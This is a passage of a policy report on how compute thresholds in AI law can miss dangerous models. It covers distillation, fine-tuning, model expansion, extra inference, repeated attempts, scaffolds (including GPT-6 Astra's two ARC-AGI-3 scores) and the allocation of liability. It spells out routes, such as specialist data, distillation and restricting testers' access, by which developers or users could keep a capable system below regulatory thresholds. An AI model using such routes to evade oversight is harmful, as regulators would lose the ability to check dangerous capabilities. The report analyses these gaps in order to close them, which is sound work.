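The results for individual levels range from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic objected that a method with such scattered results is unreliable and that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. The critic also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for much of the result. This was largely wrong, since without them the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The objection about reliability still stands. MIRI's own forecast for the following year is a more cautious 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

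Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at a factor of only 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, including progress in post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log r years.

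| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

Suppose a dangerous capability took 10^26 FLOP of training computation at the start of 2026. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a new model could reach the capability with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by early 2028. If it fell by a factor of 6 each year, a new model could do so by the spring of 2027. An American law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would almost immediately stop covering new models with the capability.

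The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers pre-training alone, and Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. The catch-up rate includes whatever later developers can borrow, including the outputs of the first model to reach the level. It is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since the danger depends on how soon others can reach the capability with little computation. But adding a separate allowance for distillation to the catch-up rate would count some of its effect twice.

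#### The first model and its successors

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. The computation used to train the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

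Below the frontier, however, the least computation a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A compute threshold is therefore much better at covering the first model to reach a capability than later models that reach it.

Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. A model below a computation threshold could therefore easily be more capable than one above it. These results come from one benchmark, and the data end before most of today's reasoning models appeared.

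#### Does progress depend on scale?

Most estimates assume that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing innovations one at a time from a small model. The 2024 study had implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the innovations tested in the 2025 paper together gave a gain of less than 10-fold at small scale.

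They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes whose benefits grow with computation. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, a group with little computation gains much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest.

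The evidence for this is indirect. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated from them to 10^23. Better data may explain much of the progress instead. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

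How long compute thresholds remain useful depends partly on whether efficiency gains vary with the scale of training. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the thresholds would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One A100 chip at full speed performs about 10^22 operations in a year. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would need only that much after 8.4 years if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, or after 5.1 years if it fell by a factor of 6. These estimates hold only if small training runs benefit as much as large ones.

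#### Raising or lowering the threshold

*The Closing Window* proposes lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but others want to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

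The two proposals suit different aims, and no single FLOP figure can serve both. The figure has to rise over time if a law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, as Article 51 is, but it has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of arithmetic as pre-training, so a FLOP count can easily include it. But most fine-tuning adds very little computation, and there are far too many fine-tuned models for any regulator to follow. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore proposed counting fine-tuning only when it totals more than 15% of the computation used to train the original model.

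They calculated this figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to its training computation raised to the power 0.15. Because the measured error varies by about 1%, it has to fall by about 2% before one can be confident that the model has improved. The computation must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

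This is a reasonable test of whether fine-tuning has made a model better in general, but a poor test of whether it has given the model one dangerous ability. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would exclude some of their own examples. They plot three families of models whose scores changed markedly with less than 10% extra computation, including one that its developer fine-tuned on mathematics. They also mention a training method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computation.

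The 15% rule also treats similar totals differently. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and adds 30% in fine-tuning, for a total of 1.04×10^26. Another starts with 9.5×10^25 and adds 10%, for a total of 1.045×10^26. Under a threshold of 10^26, the rule covers the first model but not the second, even though the second used slightly more computation. California's SB 53 avoids this by counting all of a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

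Fine-tuning may also be a larger share of training than it was when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, though Epoch AI says there is too little public data to tell how fast post-training computation has grown.

#### Fine-tuning another company's model

The rules differ more when one company modifies a model that another company trained. SB 1047's clause for this case set a minimum of 3×10^25 operations and applied only if the original was already a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted if the original was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the combined total exceeded that threshold. The bill classed lighter modifications of a covered model as "derivatives", along with exact copies and copies combined with other software.

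The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a relative threshold instead. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the two thresholds are almost the same, at 3×10^25 FLOP for the Californian one and 3.3×10^25 for the European one. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the Californian threshold would still have been 3×10^25, only 3% of the original computation, while the European one would be 3.3×10^26. A proportional threshold makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a model, since it compares each company's contribution. It makes less sense as a measure of danger, because a small change to a very capable model can matter more than a large change to a weak one.

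### Distillation and other reuse of a model

In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns from worked answers produced by an existing model, called the teacher. This takes less computation than extracting the same patterns from raw text. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two related methods developed for reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student learns from a teacher's demonstrations but can surpass the teacher. In one experiment, the student matched a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and its final performance was 42% higher. Reincarnation uses earlier systems to speed up the training of a new one. It needed 10 to 15 times less computation to match the old system and 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

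Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving from all of these methods at up to about 10 times. Individual results for distillation vary widely, and some exceed that estimate. In one set of experiments, the best student models matched ordinary models with 60% less computation, a saving of 2.5 times. MiniMA, distilled from a Llama 2 model, used 50 times less computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the measured ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation, a saving of more than 30 times.

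Some of the evidence for a tenfold saving also concerns the student's size rather than the computation used to train it. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters does not necessarily take a tenth of the computation to train. It may also match the teacher only on the tests its developer chose.

#### What a FLOP count leaves out

A count of the student's training computation leaves out the teacher's training, which used most of the computation. The EU's count would include the computation the teacher uses to generate synthetic data for the student, but this is usually a small amount. If a teacher performs 10^12 operations per token and generates 400 billion tokens, the total is 4×10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold.

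Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model is above the compute threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for reused models, at 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

A rule based on the teacher's computation covers System B in both the EU and the United States, because its teacher, A, used 3×10^26 FLOP. A threshold ten times lower covers B in the EU but not in the United States, because B itself used only 8×10^24 FLOP. B took about 37 times less computation than A, so lowering the threshold tenfold does not fully offset the saving.

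One drawback of basing the rule on the teacher is that it would cover even a tiny student that writes captions on a phone, if the student learned from a large enough model. The regulator would also have to know which teacher a developer used, and that model may never have been released. New York's legislature nevertheless named distillation in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, whereas SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not mention it.

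#### Distillation of leading models in 2026

Companies also distill their rivals' models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, collects claims by American developers that Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American models without permission. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens.

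For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune its reasoning model R1. Splitting the total equally would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is about 8 to 21 times as many, not orders of magnitude more as CNAS says. But the figures behind the total come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and the volume of data does not show how much it improved the student models.

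CNAS acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much distillation improves a model. A researcher would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and outsiders don't have the data or the model. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distilling the skills that are easiest to copy would produce this pattern, but so would concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

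The report also shows that a clause on distillation needs to define the term carefully. Besides copying a stronger model's answers and chains of reasoning, a developer can use that model to remove errors from training data or to grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The new model benefits in both cases but may never train on text the stronger model wrote, so a clause limited to training on "outputs" might not cover these methods, depending on whether a grade counts as an output.

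The American government has so far treated distillation mainly as a matter of theft. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, and a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the same month would identify and punish those responsible. These measures depend on whether the developer had permission, but a capability threshold would have to apply equally to authorised and unauthorised student models with the same capabilities.

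#### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long a capability stays with the companies that reach it first. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. This is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

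Many open-weight developers keep up with far less computation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation may be one reason, but published research and efficient engineering would have the same effect. Total spending is also weak evidence of the size of any one training run. The four-month figure is an average over general tests, so a model's ability to help with a weapon could spread faster or more slowly. Still, if an open-weight model gains a dangerous capability a few months after it first appears elsewhere, anyone with modest resources can fine-tune that model or train a student model on its outputs.

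### Expanding a smaller model

A developer can also turn a trained model into a larger one by adding parameters and training it further. Because the larger model starts from the existing weights, it needs less computation than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings between 20% and 76%, but the highest figure comes from an image model, and the best result they cite for a language model is about 60%. The experiments also used models far smaller than those at issue in the law, so the savings may not be the same at 10^25 FLOP.

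A cumulative count includes compute from both the original training and the later expansion, but it does not correct for the saving. To correct for a saving of 50%, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold for expanded models of 5×10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5×10^24 FLOP in the EU. For the largest saving, they suggest 2×10^25 and 2×10^24 FLOP.

This is probably the least urgent of the gaps. A 50% saving equals less than eight months of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, so a regulator that left its threshold unchanged for a year would lose more coverage to better algorithms than to expansion.

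### Training on specialist data

For any particular danger, most of a general model's training is on unrelated subjects. A developer who wants only one ability can leave those subjects out. System D's developer did so, and the FLOP count, though correct, does not show it.

Mathematics gives some indication of how much a narrow focus matters. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5. The difference in efficiency between models from the same developer, again measured between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose from 41 times to 186 times. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had aimed for mathematical ability in particular. If developers can do this for mathematics, total computation is likely to be a poor guide to other specialist skills as well.

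Executive Order 14110 addressed this route for one subject by setting a lower limit of 10^23 operations for biological models. But the limit applied only to models trained on "primarily" biological sequence data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5×10^25 operations, 40% of them on biological sequences. Those 2×10^25 operations are 200 times the biological limit, but neither limit applies, because most of the training data are not biological sequences and the total is below the general limit of 10^26. A drafter could close this gap by counting only the operations used on the specified data, whatever other data the model was trained on.

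The same approach would be harder to use for network intrusion. A limit of 10^23 for such data would have covered D, but the data is harder to identify. Biological sequences are easy to recognise, while the code that teaches a model to attack software is much the same as the code that teaches it to write software. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes more generally that the type of data is harder to measure than its quantity, though the type provides information that the quantity does not.

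### Combined routes and unverified reports

Developers can combine these routes. A company might enlarge an old model, train it on a stronger model's outputs and then fine-tune it on specialist data. The table shows how three compute-based rules would treat the routes that begin with an existing model. It mostly follows Pistillo and Villalobos's interpretation of those rules.

| Route | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act | SB 1047, final version (vetoed) |
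|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Unclear whether it counts | Counts towards the total | Counts only if the original is already covered |
| Distillation and other reuse | Not addressed | Not addressed, except for generating synthetic data | Possibly included as a "derivative" if the original is already covered |
| Expansion | Unclear whether it counts | Both stages probably count | Included only if the original is already covered |

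A regulator could not safely adjust a compute threshold for several routes by multiplying their savings together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the algorithmic improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for distillation combined with expansion, but those savings may overlap too. If so, a threshold lowered by the full product would cover many models less capable than the law intended.

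All of these corrections also depend on knowing how a developer made its model. Ansari notes that existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them or to find out whether distillation or fine-tuning has kept a model below a threshold. Cloud providers' bills do not show whether the training data came from the web or from another company's model.

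## Capabilities that come from tools, extra computation and combined models

System C passes the intrusion test because someone gave it tools and 200 attempts at each task. Its model took only 6×10^24 FLOP to train, and its weights are the same whether it passes or fails, so better training records would not help a regulator with this system. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 do not account for inference, the computation a trained model performs each time someone uses it.

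A capability threshold could apply to the weights, to the product as a company offers it, or to anything a user could assemble from the weights and other available parts. Nobody can test the weights entirely on their own. As Harding and Sharadin explain, the network in a language model takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each token that might come next. Other software has to turn the user's text into tokens, convert the scores into probabilities and pick a token. Every test therefore measures a larger system, and a rule has to specify how much of that system counts.

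### Longer reasoning

A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and this extra computation can make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than the most economical amount usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With a reduction of 100 times, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 while staying well below the European threshold.

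A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 1,000 times the computation costs $10. A company with millions of customers would rather pay for more training, but an attacker with one valuable target can easily afford $10. Extra inference therefore matters more for rare, high-stakes misuse than one would expect from the economics of ordinary products.

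Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that compute thresholds take inference into account. Inference is harder to count than training computation because users decide how much to run for each request, so a developer has no total to report before release. The developer could report the most computation its product allows for one task, but that limit would not apply to anyone who ran the weights on their own computers.

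### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose C's model, with its tools, has a 2% chance of breaking into a simulated network on one attempt. Over 200 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. It needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance and 114 for a 90% chance.

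This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. But a model that fails because it cannot recognise a certain flaw will probably fail again on the same network. Its 2% success rate may be an average over networks it breaks into fairly easily and networks it can never break into. If its chance of breaking into network i is pᵢ on each attempt, the expected share of networks it breaks into within n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n. The table shows four models that all succeed on 2% of first attempts.

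| Chance of success on each attempt | Networks broken into after 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% on every network | 98% |
| 4% on half the networks, zero on the rest | 50% |
| 20% on a tenth of the networks, zero on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on one network in 50, zero on the rest | 2% |

A tester who measured only first attempts could not distinguish these models. Extrapolating from a single-attempt score is therefore a poor substitute for running the 200 attempts. C completes at least half of the intrusions, so its chances of success cannot be concentrated in a small share of the networks.

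The formula can also underestimate the chance of success if the system keeps track of its failed attempts. If only one of 50 keys fits a lock, someone who picks a key at random for each try has about a 64% chance of opening it within 50 tries. Someone who sets aside each key that fails is certain to open it within 50 tries.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a success. An intruder knows when a break-in has worked. Someone with 200 different answers to a difficult scientific question may have about four correct ones, but without a way to check them, the chance of picking a correct one is only 2%. An imperfect check helps somewhat. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 14 answers remain, including the four correct ones. If each check takes weeks in a laboratory, 200 answers may be too many to check.

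A failed attempt may also prevent later ones. If one failed intrusion in ten alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, C's chance of ever getting in falls from 98% to about 17%. A simulation that lets the system start afresh after each failure leaves this out, so its result is better evidence about poorly monitored networks than about well-monitored ones.

### Tools, memory and other models

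A tool is a program the model can call, such as a search engine or an interpreter that runs code the model has written. Memory is text that the scaffold saves and gives back to the model later. Without it, a model working on a long task would begin each step with no record of earlier steps.

The tool may be another model. A general language model that plays chess badly can pass each position to a specialist chess program and report the program's move. The combined system plays as well as the chess program and can still converse like the language model. More generally, models working together can do things that none of them can do alone.

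In an early example, researchers combined six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that approximates people's preferences between answers. This result is not evidence about dangerous abilities. Harned described it in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note written while SB 1047 was still a proposal, and thought it unclear how compute thresholds would treat such a combination.

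If a regulator added up the training computation of combined models, six models trained with 4×10^24 FLOP each would total 2.4×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, although each model is below it. But the six probably learned much of the same material, so the sum overstates their combined knowledge. Counting only the largest model would ignore any gain from combining them. Testing the combination avoids both errors, but no regulator could test every combination, since the million models on Hugging Face alone make about 500 billion pairs.

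### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's leading model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter harness.

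Those two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives the scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

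At every reasoning-effort setting, changing the harness changed the score by at least 35 percentage points. On the Standard harness, successive increases from low effort added 21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling-off as typical. On the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort made little difference. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences, such as 98.6% versus 99.9%, may be due to chance.

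The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and keeps only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

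OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

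Astra's higher score did not come from more computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. Under a rule that counted inference computation, the weaker system would therefore have counted as the larger one.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score for comparisons across companies because every model gets the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

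Harding and Sharadin would question whether identical conditions make a fair comparison. The same conditions can hold one model back more than another, so they recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best, provided that it is really attempting the task. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so testing them without it is rather like testing Kevin, the vase expert, in a dark room. The higher figure is more relevant to a capability threshold because an attacker would choose the better harness. TNW adds that any developer can use the features involved.

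#### When the scaffold contains the answer

A high score may also reflect the work of whoever wrote the model's harness. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for one task.

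Keeping a record of past reasoning helps with almost any long task, so a gain from it is likely to carry over to new tasks. A hand-written strategy for one game is more like system E's memorised solutions.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes results from this harness to the model and its tools together, but Astra wrote these tools itself, so the ability depends much more on the model than it would if a person had written them.

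### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin offer a rule for deciding what counts as part of the model, which they call the "fixed point" perspective. If testers hold a feature of the scaffold constant in every evaluation, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model, while anything they vary is a background condition. Harding and Sharadin add that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that links many calls to language models, may amount to a new model.

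If every evaluation of C uses the same tools and allows 200 attempts, then by this rule the tools and attempts are part of the model, and the model can break into computer networks. If testers also run C's neural network with no tools and a single attempt, the model is only the neural network, and the tools and extra attempts are background conditions. Under the conditional analysis, a model has an ability if it succeeds in one favourable set of background conditions, and tools with 200 attempts are such a set. C's neural network therefore has the ability on this reading too, so the critic who gives the tools half the credit has not shown that the model lacks it.

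For this reasoning to give a useful definition, it has to limit the number of attempts to what someone could realistically make. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the random program UNIFORM would need about 10^94 attempts on average to produce one particular sequence of 20 tokens. A tester can also replace C's network with a much weaker one and keep everything else the same. If the system still passes, most of its capability comes from the scaffold.

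Another weakness of the fixed-point rule as a basis for law is that its result depends on how testers happen to run their tests. If ARC Prize had used only the Standard harness, that harness would have counted as part of Astra, and Astra would have been a model that scores 62.7%. Adding another harness made the first a background condition, although the network had not changed. A developer could exploit this by giving testers access only through a product with its tools switched off. The rule is a reasonable convention for researchers describing their own tests, but a law would have to specify the test conditions itself.

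The next table applies each of the three possible objects of a threshold to C, under the simple assumption that attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success on every network.

| What the threshold applies to | Test conditions | Chance of breaking into a network | Meets the 50% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, with only the software needed to run them | One attempt, no tools | At most 2% | No |
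| A product that allows 10 attempts | Tools and 10 attempts | 18% | No |
| Anything a user could assemble | Tools and 200 attempts | 98% | Yes |

The product's limit of 10 attempts per account protects the public only if users can't get around it. Someone with 20 accounts has 200 attempts, and someone with the weights has as many as they can pay for. On the other hand, a developer can't test its model with "anything a user could assemble", because that includes tools nobody has written yet. It can test only with the scaffolds and budgets that exist or that it can reasonably foresee.

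### Rules for models and proposals for systems

Most of the American definitions described earlier apply to a model and count the computation used to train it, so a new scaffold can't bring a model within them. The EU Act is less strict about this than Ansari's description suggests, because the Commission may consider a model's tools when deciding whether to designate the model. But designation still applies to the general-purpose model, so the Commission would be designating C's network and not C.

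The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside audits that would cover systems as well as models. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. It warns against "abstraction errors", which occur when an evaluator examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. Judging C by a test of its network with one attempt and no tools would be an example.

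The paper counts a company as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends a model's capabilities, including by adding tools. Whoever turned C's network into C could therefore be a developer without training anything. But the proposal would cover C only if C were close to the best systems in general ability, and it deals mainly with models whose weights are private. It also leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems. Whether the proposal covers a company could therefore depend on whether the company is integrating a system or significantly extending its capabilities, and the company could not always know in advance which of these it was doing.

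Covering systems also means that a result can go out of date even if the weights don't change. ARC Prize's verified score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. This is a vendor's figure, and the comparison is fair only if both tests used equivalent games. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia also let the model complete every level. If results like these hold for dangerous tasks, a model could cross a capability threshold months after release because of software someone else wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those no longer hold.

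### Who is responsible for an assembled system

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company that trains a model, builds an agent around it and sells the result bears both the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and its duties for systems. If the agent's provider uses another company's model, the other company keeps the model duties. The agent's provider must obtain the model's technical documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes another role, the deployer, who uses a system under their own authority.

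According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25 of the Act if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule on substantial modification as one for high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on a system's intended use. For general-purpose models, the Commission's one-third rule of thumb counts only training computation. Writing a scaffold uses none, so it doesn't count as a modification by that measure.

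Suppose one company publishes C's weights, volunteers write the scaffold, and a user rents computers for the 200 attempts. C's training used less than 10^25 FLOP, the volunteers trained nothing, and the user obtained only ordinary software and computing time, so none of them has crossed a compute threshold. The dangerous capability exists only once the user combines the parts.

Real agents can have more contributors than this. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists a base model, a coordinating framework, plug-ins, a document retrieval system, the user's stored data and subordinate agents, which different parties may supply. Most of these parties know little about the others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a company can't see, usually just past the firms it has contracts with. *Regulating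 autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they will use a system for, but may not know of faults that others have found earlier in the chain.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of who controls each layer of a system, from the computers to the records of what the system did. Whoever controls a layer would be liable when it fails. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. This approach works well for a defect, such as a plug-in that leaks passwords, but less well for C. C's model, tools and rented computers all do what their suppliers promised, and the danger comes from using them together.

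There is a good case for placing the main duty on the model's supplier. *Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on companies at the start of the supply chain because an improvement there benefits every product built on the model. The supplier can also test its model with widely available scaffolds and a realistic number of attempts before release. But it can't reasonably answer for every later combination, so a company that sells an assembled system should have to test that system. Williams and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, would start with duties on the original suppliers and voluntary guidance for companies that modify or build on models, before regulating those companies directly.

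When a user assembles a system privately, cloud companies could keep records of who runs large amounts of inference, as some researchers already propose for training. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, though this readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. The ratings are largely his own judgement, since a second rater checked only seven and agreed exactly on five, and they are based on evidence from large commercial providers. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer has no provider to keep records or refuse service, so the last chance to apply a safeguard is before the supplier releases the weights.

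## Different internal computations behind the same performance

Two models can also give the same answers through quite different computations. Philosophers have debated multiple realisability, the thesis that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental state or perform the same function, since the 1960s.

Hilary Putnam used the idea in 1967 to argue against the view that pain is a particular state of the brain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses have very different nervous systems, so if all of them can feel pain, pain can't be a single physical state. He proposed defining a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what behaviour and other mental states it causes. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences other than physics. Economic laws, for example, apply to payments in shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have no interesting physical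 property in common. A functional definition of an AI capability also assumes that physically different things can play the same role.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisation is as common as this suggests, because not every physical difference makes for a different realisation. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with geared wings are better candidates for multiple realisation, because they remove corks in different ways. Shapiro also posed a dilemma. If two mechanisms differ only in irrelevant ways, they are the same mechanism, and if they differ in relevant ways, they may share little beyond the function itself. Two models that pass a test by relevantly different means may likewise have little else in common, which makes the score a poor guide to what either will do outside the test.

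### Two ways of adding on a circle

Interpretability research tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which calculates a number, called its activation, from numbers in earlier layers. A circuit is a set of connected components that together account for a particular behaviour. Interest in circuits has grown, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that there are other ways to describe a mechanism.

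A common test case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that with 12 numbers 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers. One design used standard attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes to each step, while the other gave every part a fixed, equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers around circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks then used different procedures to add them.

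The network with standard attention used the "clock" procedure, which adds angles. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

The network with fixed attention used the "pizza" procedure, which finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1.

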